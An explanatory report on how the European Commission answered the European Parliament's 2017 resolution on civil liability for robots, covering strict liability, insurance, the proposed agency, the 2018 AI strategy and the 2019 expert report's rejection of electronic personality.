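# The European Commission's response to the European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution

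## What the Parliament asked for and how the Commission replied in 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots. In it, members asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to draft a law on who pays when a robot causes damage. Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, had steered the text through the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI). The resolution became famous for a single clause about "electronic persons", although most of it deals with more ordinary matters such as insurance, road testing, the training of surgeons and data protection.

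The Commission answered in stages. It replied in writing in May 2017 and published a policy paper on artificial intelligence in April 2018. In November 2019 it received a non-binding report on liability from independent experts. Parliament never got the directive on robots it wanted, though a new EU law on defective products, passed in 2024, covers some of the same issues.

### The right to ask and the right to refuse

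In most fields, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, can amend, adopt or reject a proposal but cannot make one themselves. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a majority of all Parliament's members, not just of those voting, to request a proposal from the Commission. The Commission need not comply, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU-wide liability rules* (2017) noted after the robotics vote, but it must give reasons if it refuses. Under a 2010 framework agreement between the two institutions, the Commission has three months to tell Parliament what it intends to do.

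### Fault, strict liability and the defective product

Suppose a robot lawnmower leaves its owner's garden and injures a child next door. Under fault liability, people must pay for damage they cause intentionally or carelessly. The child's family would have to show, for instance, that the owner knew the boundary sensor had failed and switched the mower on anyway. Under strict liability, the duty to pay arises whether or not anyone was careless, so the family would need to prove only the injury and that the mower caused it.

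The Product Liability Directive, an EU law of 1985, makes producers strictly liable, but only for defective products. The family would not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. It would still have to prove the injury, a defect in the mower, and a causal link between them.

Parliament thought the existing rules would fail because they depended on finding a defect. A robotic mower that has learned a route over several months in one garden may cause harm even if no part is broken and no line of code is faulty. Parliament's resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), described robots that "autonomously learn from their own variable experience" and behave in ways nobody could foresee. It concluded that the existing rules would not be enough.

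The Parliament overstated the directive's limits a little when it confined it to "manufacturing defects" in one recital (the numbered reasons that open an EU text). The directive treats a product as defective when it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect, so bad design and poor warnings also count. A mower that could teach itself to cross into the neighbour's garden might well fail that test. Proving the defect would be harder, because the family cannot easily look inside the machine. The 1985 law also let the producer avoid liability in some cases, for example by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, which is an awkward defence to allow for a machine that changes afterwards.

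### What Parliament wanted

Seven requests matter for what came later, and Parliament did not press them all with the same force.

| Request | Where | How Parliament put it |
|---|---|---|
| A liability law | Paragraphs 51 and 65 | A formal request for a proposal |
| Compulsory insurance | Paragraphs 57 and 59(a), annex | An option to study in the main text, a firm recommendation in the annex |
| A compensation fund | Paragraphs 58 and 59(b) to (e), annex | The same |
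| Electronic personality | Paragraph 59(f) | An option to study |
| Definitions and registration of smart robots | Paragraphs 1 and 2, annex | A call for common definitions, and for a register "where relevant and necessary" |
| An ethics code | Paragraph 11, annex | A draft, which Parliament wrote itself |
| An EU robotics agency | Paragraphs 16 and 17 | Something for the Commission to consider |

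Parliament's main request was a liability law, but it left the law's central rule open. Members wanted the Commission to decide first between strict liability and a "risk management approach", in which the person best placed to reduce the risk and deal with its effects pays, whether or not that person was negligent. Whichever rule the Commission chose, victims of harm other than property damage were not to receive less compensation merely because a machine had caused it.

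Parliament thought that, once it is clear who bears ultimate responsibility, each party's liability should depend on the instructions it gave the robot and on how autonomous the robot is. The longer someone has trained a robot, the greater that trainer's responsibility should be. But Parliament also warned against confusing what a robot learned from its trainer with what it learned on its own. A court would have to tell the two apart, and the resolution contains no method for doing so.

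The Parliament meant the insurance, the fund and the register to work together. Producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to take out insurance, as car owners do. The fund would pay where no insurance existed. Each robot would have a registration number linking it to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and the limit on what the fund would pay for damage to property. A manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributed to the fund might have limited liability in return.

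The definition of a "smart robot" required "at least a minor physical support", meaning a body of some kind. This restriction has aged badly. Although Parliament referred throughout to "robotics and AI", a program running on a distant server does not obviously have a body.

Parliament supplied a voluntary ethics code for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Under the designers' licence, robots should have kill switches and their decisions should be possible to reconstruct afterwards. The engineers' code states that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents.

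Parliament phrased its remaining two points as requests, though commentary often treats them as demands. In paragraph 16 it asked the Commission only "to consider the designation of a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence". The agency would supply "the technical, ethical and regulatory expertise needed to support the relevant public actors" in the EU and its member states. In paragraph 17 Parliament added that the agency should have a proper budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts, who would monitor how people use robots, identify good practice and, where appropriate, recommend rules.

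Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions" when assessing the impact of its future law, and listed six options. The last, option (f), was electronic personality, which meant "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run". "At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could then have "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots "make autonomous decisions or otherwise interact with third parties independently". Three paragraphs earlier, members had written that responsibility must lie with a human, "at least at the present stage".

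In paragraph 65, Parliament made its formal Article 225 request for a directive following the recommendations in the annex. The annex includes compulsory insurance, the fund and the register, but not electronic personality. It mentions the agency only as a possible keeper of the register, if the agency is created. Electronic personality and the agency, the two most contested ideas in the resolution, were therefore outside the formal request, and on a strict reading the Commission could turn down both without refusing it.

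### Which vote count is right

Sources give different figures for the final vote. The German broadcaster DW reported 396 votes to 123. *Civil law rules on robotics*, the summary in the European Parliament's database of procedures, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack, an independent site that tracks EU procedures, repeats those figures.

The European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of the official minutes, records that members passed the resolution as a whole by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The figure of 451 votes comes from a separate ballot a few lines higher in the vote table, on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a recital about who "could be held strictly liable" for a robot's acts, and was evidently copied by mistake.

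The slip obscures how close the resolution came to failing. An Article 225 request needed a majority of Parliament's 751 seats, or 376 votes, so abstaining had the same effect as voting against. The resolution received 396 votes, 20 more than it needed.

The European Parliament's vote table also shows where members were divided. An attempt to delete the electronic persons clause failed by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions. Members voted by a wider margin, 412 to 202, to have the Commission look into whether the proposed agency should run the robot register. They voted 328 to 286 to delete a call for a debate on a basic income. Delvaux, quoted by EU Reporter, was pleased that her report had passed but blamed a "right-wing coalition" of liberals, Christian Democrats and conservatives for ignoring the possible loss of jobs.

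### What Carlos Moedas told Parliament

The Commission had made its position fairly clear in the plenary debate of 15 February, the day before the vote. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, spoke on behalf of Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner. His opening speech is in English in the Hungarian edition of the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017). He thanked Delvaux warmly, praised SPARC, the Commission's robotics research partnership with 700 million euros of EU money, and then made five points about the law that Parliament was asking for.

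The Commission replied that EU legislation already applied to robots, including the rules on machinery, general product safety, medical devices, civil drones and personal data. It was looking at whether any of these rules needed adjusting. It accepted that innovators, investors and consumers need legal certainty about liability, but said that digital technology makes it hard to determine who is liable. It was therefore consulting on liability, following a paper on the data economy from the month before, and evaluating the Product Liability Directive with new technologies in mind. It expected experiments, such as cross-border corridors for automated cars, to produce data and experience that would help in "designing a suitable legal framework". It also said that any legislation should be neutral between technologies and able to last.

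The first of these points is weaker than it sounds, because Parliament had asked about compensation and nearly every law on Moedas's list is a safety law. Safety laws set requirements that manufacturers must meet before selling a machine, but they mostly leave open who compensates people if the machine still harms them. The data protection rules do provide for compensation, but for misuse of personal data. The relevant existing law was the Product Liability Directive, and Moedas said the Commission did not yet know whether it was adequate.

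His case for testing first is better. In early 2017 Europe had very few autonomous machines in public places and hardly any court cases about them. A liability rule written then would have rested largely on guesses about which accidents would happen and who could have prevented them. But waiting means that people injured in the meantime have to rely on the old rules. Jan Philipp Albrecht, for the Greens, made roughly this objection in the chamber. He was surprised at how reticent the Commission was. He said that a hacker braking a self-driving car to a standstill on the motorway is a problem we have today. He wanted a natural or legal person behind every decision a robot makes, with no gaps in liability.

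Other members thought even the resolution went too fast. Michał Boni, who had written the civil liberties committee's opinion, said this was "not the time for strong regulation" and preferred codes of conduct. Angel Dzhambazki, speaking for the conservatives, called a legislative proposal premature and worried that citizens would pay for the insurance scheme and the agency.

Moedas did not mention electronic personality or the agency in that speech. He closed by saying that the issues needed wider consultation and deeper analysis before the Commission could draw conclusions, "including on the possible legislative needs".

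### The reply of May 2017

Parltrack lists the Commission's formal answer as SP(2017)310. A summary by the law firm Covington in the National Law Review dates the answer to 16 May 2017, the day of the deadline, exactly three months after the vote. The summary describes a series of initiatives, some concerning EU law on product safety and liability for defective products. The Commission also planned ways to certify and insure self-driving cars, and substantial funding for research.

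The Commission responded selectively to Parliament's requests. Parliament had asked for a liability law, but the Commission offered more work on the existing product rules and no directive on robots, as Moedas had described in February. This postponed the decision on legislation, which the Commission had neither ruled out nor promised.

Parliament had pointed to motor insurance as a model for insuring other kinds of robot. The Commission's plans, as Covington described them, covered only cars, so they did nothing for someone hurt by a delivery robot or a care robot. Cars were by far the easiest place to start, because EU law already requires owners to insure them, and a victim can claim on the policy largely regardless of whether a person or a computer was steering.

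The initiatives that Covington listed at the top of its summary do not include a general compensation fund, a register of robots or a common definition of a smart robot. The research money responded to Parliament's request for more support for SPARC, but it does not affect who pays for an accident. Ethics was an easier subject for the two institutions. Moedas had already agreed that work on robots needed an ethical approach grounded in the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, though he had not endorsed Parliament's draft code.

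Those initiatives also include nothing on electronic personality, a status the Commission has never proposed. Parliament had asked for a study of the option as part of the impact assessment for a new law, but no new law was under way, so there was no such assessment.

### The agency, and the office that came later

The Commission clearly declined to create the agency and offered a high-level advisory body instead, which it set up in 2018 as the High-Level Expert Group on AI.

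Members had raised several of the arguments against an agency in the February debate. Dita Charanzová, who wrote the internal market committee's opinion, told colleagues to reject it along with the report's general fearfulness. João Pimenta Lopes, from the left, objected to yet another EU body that would limit what each state could decide. Parliament had also acknowledged in the resolution that an agency would cost money. Victor Negrescu, a Romanian Social Democrat, supported the idea and hoped to see the agency in Romania.

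The refusal fits the rest of the Commission's position. Parliament wanted a permanent body to oversee robots and recommend rules, and the Commission had not decided whether it wanted new rules at all. An advisory group is cheap and easy to disband. It also leaves every decision with the Commission, which may have been part of the appeal.

The idea of an EU agency returned during the negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's draft of April 2021 proposed only a board of national authorities to coordinate enforcement. In its negotiating position of June 2023, Parliament replaced the board with an "AI Office", an independent EU body with its own legal personality, a secretariat and a seat in Brussels. This was closer to an agency than anything the Commission had offered. The Commission adopted the name in January 2024, but its decision set up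 the European AI Office as part of its own digital policy department. The final AI Act, which entered into force that August, kept the office there and also kept the board of national authorities.

The AI Office differs from the agency Parliament asked for in 2017 because it has no legal personality of its own and its staff answer to the Commission. In the Act, the term "AI Office" means the Commission carrying out certain tasks. Parliament was thinking of physical machines in traffic, hospitals and homes, whereas the office's strongest powers concern general-purpose AI models, the large systems behind chatbots and many other products. The Act also provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, run by the Commission, which loosely resembles the register Parliament wanted.

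However, the AI Office helps to enforce a law, the AI Act, whereas the agency Parliament proposed in 2017 would only have advised, monitored and made recommendations. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through the office since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents from a provider, test a model, and require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines run up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. None of that money goes to people injured by machines, because the Act, like the laws Moedas listed in 2017, does not settle who compensates them.

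## The 2018 Communication and its paper on liability

On 25 April 2018, eleven months after its reply to Parliament, the Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (the 2018 Communication), a general strategy for artificial intelligence. It is a policy paper, not a law. Its 19 pages deal mostly with research money, data and skills, and about one page concerns machines that injure people.

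The Commission aimed to raise investment in AI and get more firms and public bodies to use it, to prepare Europeans for changes in their work, and to ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". Liability came under the third aim, alongside data protection and ethics guidelines. Parliament had made a liability law its main request, but the Commission treated liability as one open question within an industrial strategy. In the European Parliament's study *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), Andrea Bertolini headed the history of these years "a great reversal". According to CADE's summary of the study, *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*, liability reform began as the cornerstone of EU policy on AI and then gave way to rules meant to prevent harm. Liability was already no longer central in 2018, though the Commission had not yet proposed a general AI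 law.

The Commission worried about Europe falling behind in AI investment. By its figures, private investors put 2.4 to 3.2 billion euros into AI in Europe in 2016, compared with 6.5 to 9.7 billion in Asia and 12.1 to 18.6 billion in North America. It promised about 1.5 billion euros for 2018 to 2020 from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, an increase of around 70%. Its better-known target of at least 20 billion euros by the end of 2020 was a three-year total for public and private investment combined. The Commission put spending in 2017 at 4 to 5 billion and hoped for about 7 billion a year from 2018 to 2020. It wanted at least 20 billion every year only after 2020.

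The Commission planned retraining schemes and wanted to open an existing EU fund for redundant workers to people who lose their jobs to automation. Delvaux had complained in 2017 that her colleagues were ignoring job losses, and these plans may have addressed her concern better than her own resolution did.

The Commission covered that resolution in half a sentence and a footnote. It wrote that Parliament had "made wide-ranging recommendations on civil law rules on robotics", and the rest of the sentence concerns an opinion from another EU body. The full text does not mention a robotics agency, a register of robots or electronic personality. The only agency it mentions is the existing Fundamental Rights Agency, in two footnotes.

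The Commission also dropped the requirement that the machine have a body, so AI systems could be "purely software-based", like voice assistants or search engines. Such a broad definition makes a single liability rule harder to write, since a search engine and a lawnmower cause different kinds of harm.

The Commission came closest to answering Parliament on electronic personality in a reply to journalists. Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the industry commissioner, ruled out ever treating robots as humans, according to Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* (2018). Her reply did not quite address what Parliament had raised, because a company has legal personality and can owe damages without being treated as a human.

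### Why the Commission proposed no liability law

The Commission described the problem much as Parliament had. It said that AI products depend on many connected parts and make decisions on their own, and that advanced robots "may act in ways that were not envisaged" when they were first switched on. It concluded only that general and sector-specific rules "may need to be reviewed".

By then the Commission had evaluated two laws. It found that some provisions of the Machinery Directive, the main safety law for robots, did not explicitly address digital technologies, and said it would examine whether to change them. It planned to issue guidance explaining the main terms of the Product Liability Directive, but not to amend it for the time being.

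The Commission proposed no liability law because it was still assessing whether the existing rules were "fit for purpose", with help to come from an expert group. Moedas had told Parliament much the same fourteen months earlier. The Commission had done real work since then, but it did not say what finding would lead it to propose a law, so the assessment could continue indefinitely.

### Four features, four kinds of accident

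Most of that work went into a staff paper published the same day, the European Commission's *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018), numbered SWD(2018) 137. In it, officials offered a "first mapping" of the problems for the expert group to build on and said that their views "do not constitute political commitments".

The officials picked out four features that make it hard to assign liability:

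- **Complexity.** Different firms supply the device, the software, the data and the connection, so it is hard to find out which of them caused a failure.
- **Autonomy.** A machine that learns may do damage that nobody can trace to a defect or to a human mistake.
- **Dependence on data.** A firm that supplies wrong data may be providing a service, and the Product Liability Directive does not cover services.
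- **Openness.** The producer or somebody else can install updates after the sale, and an update may remove one danger and add another.

They then tried out existing law on four kinds of accident, with hardly any court decisions to go on.

Suppose a parcel drone flies itself from a warehouse and falls on someone. The officials thought that aircraft law in most member states would make the operator strictly liable. The operator is whoever controls the drone's overall use, even if they don't steer it. The victim would have to prove only that the drone caused the damage, so its autonomy would not weaken the claim. Where no such law applies, the victim would have to show that the operator was at fault, for instance by flying in dangerous weather or skipping maintenance, or that the drone was defective. The officials also gave a real example from the UK in 2017, when a drone flew into a crane that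 had been put up after the drone's data was programmed.

The officials reached much the same conclusion about self-driving cars, because the holder of a car is typically strictly liable and the insurer pays. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The officials described three American crashes. A Google car hit a bus at 2 miles per hour in 2016, and an Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona five weeks before the paper came out. Also in 2016, a Tesla driver died when the car ran under a truck that its autopilot had failed to detect. The authority that investigated the Tesla crash found no specific defect in the autopilot. That case does not fit well with the officials' fairly reassuring account, because compulsory motor insurance protects other people, not the driver of the insured car, and without a defect the driver has no claim against the manufacturer under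 the Product Liability Directive.

In a harder example, an app automatically switches off a smoke detector in a connected home to save energy, the house burns down and the fire spreads next door. The homeowner may have a claim in contract against a seller or the app's provider, but to use the Product Liability Directive, the homeowner would have to prove which part of the system failed. The neighbour has no contract with any of these companies and would generally have to show that the homeowner did something wrong. Fire insurance would probably pay the homeowner, but the insurer would then have the same difficulty establishing who was liable.

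Victims of cyber-attacks have the most difficulty getting compensation. The attacker is liable but usually anonymous. The victim might sue the maker of a hacked device, but the officials could not say whether a product is defective just because nobody can update it. The maker might also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the weakness when the product went on sale. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, which spread through outdated Windows computers, it was unclear how liability would be divided among the people who wrote the malware, the users who had not installed the patch and the company that sold the insecure code.

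These cases support Parliament's position more than the officials acknowledged. Victims do well in the two situations where the law already provides strict liability, which for cars is combined with compulsory insurance. Parliament had wanted the Commission to consider extending that combination to other robots.

### The questions the officials left open

The officials called the choice between fault and strict liability "a fundamental question to explore". No strict liability rule existed for AI systems in general, so they looked for analogies. They found a useful one for autonomous machines in countries that make owners strictly liable for harm their animals cause, because animals are unpredictable. Some laws on collapsing buildings, by contrast, let the owner escape liability by proving reasonable care. If courts treated a robot lawnmower like a building, an owner who had followed the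 instructions and installed every update would owe nothing to a child it injured. The officials recognized that a machine might do damage even if its owner had used it perfectly, and that it was unclear what else the owner could have done.

The usual argument for strict liability is that a person who creates a risk for their own benefit should pay for the resulting damage. But if a defect caused the damage, an owner who has paid the victim will want the money back from the producer, and must prove the defect under the Product Liability Directive. Strict liability would therefore shift the task of proving a defect from the victim to the owner or the owner's insurer, which is still an improvement because an insurer can afford to hire engineers to investigate.

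The European Commission's officials also left open who should bear the burden of proof. National laws sometimes make the defendant disprove fault, often because the defendant knows far more about what went wrong, and the officials listed such a reversal as something to assess. They also suggested discussing whether companies along the supply chain should have to buy insurance, as car owners do. They did not settle whether victims should recover purely economic losses, whether to cap compensation, or whether any new law should cover all technologies or one sector at a time. Their questions did not cover the compensation fund, the register or electronic personality.

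### The May 2018 report on defective products

Twelve days later, the European Commission published *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws* (2018), which gave the results of the first evaluation of the Product Liability Directive since 1985. The Commission found that the directive was still "an adequate tool". But terms such as "product", "producer" and "defect" had become less clear now that manufacturers sell goods together with services and others alter the goods after sale.

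The hardest step for injured people was proving that a defect had caused the damage. Consumer organisations complained that victims must pay for the evidence in advance and know much less about the product than its maker does. The Commission accepted the complaint but insisted that the requirement to prove this "cannot be set aside". It cited rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that soften the requirement. National courts may rely on serious and consistent evidence of a defect even where the science is inconclusive, and may treat a pacemaker as defective because others from the same series have a potential defect.

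There was little evidence on new technology. Outside researchers found 798 claims from 2000 to 2016, and the Commission thought the true number was probably higher. Only one court case specifically concerned emerging digital technology, a Bulgarian dispute about a data storage unit. The Commission drew no definite conclusion, which seems right, because one case in 17 years might mean that few such products had yet hurt anyone, or that people who were hurt saw no way of proving it. The Commission said it would keep strict liability for producers and update the directive's terms if necessary.

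### Reactions, and Parliament's resolution of February 2019

Business groups and trade unions received the 2018 Communication fairly well, as Agence Europe reported. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wanted more concrete action on liability and safety.

Parliament took longer to respond because its committees spent six months arguing over which of them should lead. The industry committee was chosen, with the British Conservative Ashley Fox as rapporteur. JURI gave only an opinion, which Parltrack lists under Delvaux's name. On 12 February 2019 members passed the resolution by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions. The majority was far larger than in 2017, but the text was much vaguer. Agence Europe's *MEPs want artificial intelligence to be 'made in Europe', 'ethical' and 'human-centred'* quotes a parliamentary source who regretted the "dissolution of the message" in a document of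 more than 60 pages.

This time Parliament made no formal request for a law under Article 225. The European Parliament's *A comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) has three paragraphs on liability. Members welcomed the liability expert group, regretted that the Commission had proposed no law before the 2019 elections, and said that AI engineers or their employers should remain accountable for the effects of their systems. Those paragraphs contain nothing on insurance, a fund or electronic personality. Elsewhere members wrote that only human beings can be fully autonomous, which is hard to reconcile with holding a robot responsible for its own decisions. They also urged caution about a comprehensive AI law, which the Commission proposed two years later.

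Members had, however, expanded their request for an agency. In 2017 they had asked for an advisory body, but now they asked the Commission and the member states to consider a regulator for AI and algorithmic decisions, which would investigate suspected rights violations and approve or reject algorithms in highly sensitive fields.

Karmenu Vella, the environment commissioner, answered for the Commission the evening before the vote. He said there was no liability proposal because "the substance is very complex". He promised a report on gaps in the law for early summer and did not mention an agency. His speech appears in English in the Greek edition of the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Μια ολοκληρωμένη ευρωπαϊκή βιομηχανική πολιτική για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη και τη ρομποτική* (2019).

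### Which promises the Commission kept

The Commission had promised draft ethics guidelines by the end of 2018. In June of that year it appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published a draft in December. The group's final report dates from 8 April 2019, according to a European Parliament committee report (2020).

In the final guidelines, the group asked that AI be lawful, ethical and robust. It started from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and drew seven requirements from them, including human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. The guidelines include a list of questions that developers can use to check their own systems. They are voluntary and mostly leave out legal duties, so they are of little use to someone seeking compensation.

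This group resembles the advisory body that the Commission had offered in 2017 in place of an agency, but any link between the two is an inference. In the 2018 Communication, the Commission tied its call for experts to the European AI Alliance, a new forum for companies, unions and other interested groups, and did not refer to the earlier offer. Parliament welcomed the group in 2019 without treating it as an answer to its request for an agency.

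The Commission did worse on liability. It had promised guidance on the Product Liability Directive by mid-2019 but appears never to have issued it, and in 2022 it proposed to replace the directive instead. The report on gaps in safety and liability law was also due by mid-2019, but the Commission published it nearly eight months late, on 19 February 2020 (European Parliament, 2020). By then the independent experts had delivered their own report.

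## Why the 2019 expert report rejected legal personality for AI

The Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018, a month before the 2018 Communication, and split it into two formations. One advised on the Product Liability Directive. The other, the New Technologies Formation, examined liability law as a whole and wrote *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019).

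The formation had 16 listed members, mostly academic lawyers, from eleven European countries. It met ten times from June 2018 to May 2019. Technical experts joined the members to work through cases such as autonomous cars, drones and smart homes. A notice at the front of the report attributes its views to the authors alone. The Commission chose the members but did not write their findings and was free to ignore them.

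The experts could recommend changes to both national and EU law, but only on non-contractual liability, the duty to compensate someone with whom you have no contract, such as a pedestrian run over by a delivery robot. Their mandate did not cover contracts or safety standards.

### The argument behind finding 8

In the eighth of their 34 findings, the experts concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for liability purposes, and they gave their reasons in little more than a page.

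The experts first conceded that legal personality comes in many forms, and that companies have only some of the rights that people have. In theory, the law could give a robot duties and no rights. The experts mentioned that electronic personality may raise ethical issues, but they did not base their argument on them.

The experts argued first that harm from even fully autonomous machines is "generally reducible to risks" for which the law can hold people, or existing legal persons such as companies, responsible. Treating the harm as a risk removes the need to trace a robot's decision back to a human, which Parliament had worried nobody could do. The law can instead hold responsible whoever put the machine on the street and benefits from it. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at Harvard, had made a similar point to Gizmodo in 2018, saying that a cat also makes autonomous decisions but nobody holds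 it legally responsible.

Where existing rules leave no one liable, the experts preferred adding new rules for people and companies rather than creating a new category of legal person. Their main reason was that whoever is liable must be able to pay, and a robot owns nothing. A law on electronic personality would therefore have to give each robot a fund, and somebody would have to pay into it. Victims could claim only what the fund contained, so the fund would cap liability.

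The experts expected victims to try to get around the cap on liability by suing the people or companies behind the robot. The experts called this "piercing the electronic veil", after the company law term "piercing the corporate veil", which describes how creditors of a company that cannot pay sometimes persuade a court to make its shareholders pay. Legislators could instead let machines earn and own money, but they would then also have to settle how a machine acquires property and enters into binding transactions.

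### A car that owes half a million euros

The experts illustrated the argument with the example of a fully autonomous car that would itself be liable for accidents. They gave no figures, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose the car hits a cyclist and causes 500,000 euros of damage. Under the rules in most member states, the owner is strictly liable and the owner's insurer pays the cyclist the full amount.

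Now suppose a new law makes the car liable instead of its owner, and the car's fund holds 100,000 euros. The cyclist collects 100,000 and is 400,000 short, so she has good reason to sue the owner, who benefited from the car. If the court disregards the car's separate legal personality and holds the owner liable, she gets the rest, but only after the delay and legal costs of a second claim. If the court refuses, she bears the loss herself. Either way she is worse off than she was when the law held the owner liable, and the owner may pay only a fifth of the damage.

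If the fund instead holds 500,000 euros, or someone has insured the car for that amount, the cyclist receives 500,000 euros, as she would have without the new law. The car did not earn the money, so the owner or the manufacturer still pays, as owners do now through their insurance premiums. Legal personality changes only the name of the defendant, and the experts called it "a mere formality" in this case.

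The example suits the experts' case fairly well because the law already protects victims of car accidents. A child injured by a robot lawnmower may get nothing if the family cannot prove a defect or carelessness. The family would be better off if the mower had 100,000 euros of its own. They would be better off still if the law made the mower's owner strictly liable, with insurance for 500,000 euros, and this would not require a new kind of legal person. But that comparison relies on a reform that did not exist in 2019.

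### What the finding leaves open

The experts wrote in their reasoning that there is "currently" no need for legal personality. The word does not appear in finding 8 or the executive summary, where they wrote more firmly that harm "can and should be attributable to existing persons or bodies". They stressed that they had looked only at liability and took no position on company law, such as whether an AI could sit on a board.

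Company law may matter more than it seemed to in 2019. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that existing statutes on limited liability companies already allow an operating agreement to give legal effect to what an algorithm does. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts, software could then direct a company without new legislation. If Bayern is right, an AI system could use a company to get much of what electronic personality would offer. So far, no AI system is a legal person in its own right.

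### The open letter of 2018

The best-known attack on electronic personality was an earlier open letter, written while the Commission was drafting the 2018 Communication. Organised by Nathalie Nevejans, who taught law at the University of Artois, it urged the Commission not to create the status. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) reported 156 signatories from 14 countries. By 8 June there were 257, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), a post by one of the signatories. They included Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics, and Raja Chatila, a former president of an international society of robotics engineers.

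The signatories called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Euronews (2018) quoted them. They thought science fiction had led Parliament to overestimate what robots can do and misunderstand their unpredictability. They rejected basing the status on the legal model for humans, companies or trusts. If a robot were a person in the way humans are, it would have rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with human rights. If it were a person in the way companies are, it would need humans to represent and direct it, and in their view a robot has none.

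The human rights objection does not address Parliament's request, which concerned only a status for paying damages. James Hughes, a sociologist who spoke to Gizmodo, called that part of the letter circular. The objection about companies is also weak, since a law could appoint people to represent the robot.

Nevejans gave Delcker a better argument, that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". The Expert Group's point about the cap is in effect a more detailed version of this worry, because an owner or manufacturer who risks 100,000 euros instead of 500,000 has less reason to be careful. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it had given a passenger about fares, but the tribunal refused to treat the chatbot as separate from the airline.

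The Expert Group cited the letter only to show that Parliament's idea was controversial. The signatories thought existing civil law was good enough to deal with liability, whereas the group wanted to change it.

### Parliament's reasons and Delvaux's defence

Members of the European Parliament argued in the resolution's recitals that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it is a simple tool for its maker, owner or user. Existing rules work when a human could have foreseen and avoided the harm, but members feared that when a robot decides for itself, nobody could identify who must pay. Delvaux (2016), in her draft *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, had gone further and called for rules on how a machine itself "can be held – partly or entirely – responsible". Parliament softened this into an open question.

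In the same recitals, Parliament accepted that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Strict liability does not require the harm to have been foreseeable, so it answers most of the concern about unpredictable robots. For a physical robot with a known owner, the experts' reply to Parliament is sufficient.

Delvaux hardly disagreed. In a press release on 13 April 2018, she answered the open letter by saying that Parliament had only asked for a study and that the signatories had read only part of her report. *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, by Hansens, adds that she personally preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. A few days later, in Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018), she described electronic personality as something like the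 personality of a company, and as a way to raise money for victims when a robot is so autonomous that no one can be held liable. She acknowledged the criticism that companies might then take bigger risks. The experts would answer that a compensation fund can provide this money without making the robot a person.

Parliament's second argument, about machines that choose their trading partners, negotiate and conclude contracts, fell outside the experts' mandate. One of the 16 members, Pagallo, had already written about it, however. *Apples, oranges, robots* (Pagallo, 2018) distinguishes legal personality from the lesser status of an agent that can create rights and obligations for somebody else. In ancient Rome, enslaved people had no legal personality but could trade with a fund called the *peculium*, which limited what the master could lose and gave trading partners something to claim against.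 Pagallo did not propose copying the Roman model. He considered it an empirical question whether some such status makes sense for AI, and he favoured legal experiments such as Japan's special zones for testing robots.

A cap on liability does less harm in contracts than in accidents because a trader, unlike an accident victim, can check beforehand how much money is available to cover a machine's liabilities and refuse to deal with it. Finding 8 therefore does little to weaken the case for some limited status in contract law. But ordinary companies may already serve that purpose, as *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out. The paper also notes that the law of slavery is a poor precedent.

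### Bertolini's study for JURI

Delvaux had named Andrea Bertolini, a law professor in Pisa, as one of the experts behind the idea of a company-like status. In a study on AI and civil liability that he completed for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in July 2020, Bertolini took a more cautious position than her account suggests.

Bertolini treated AI systems as products and saw no reason to give them rights or hold them responsible. It is always possible in theory to find a human who is liable, even if the lawsuit is slow and expensive. But a legal person can also be a mere device, as a company is, and Bertolini listed four purposes for which the device might suit a particular class of AI systems:

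- to coordinate several parties when it is hard to tell who did what
- to separate assets and limit liability
- to make the people with a financial interest in the system register and disclose it
- to tax the system more or less heavily than others

For most existing applications, and perhaps all of them, Bertolini thought other legal tools would do better.

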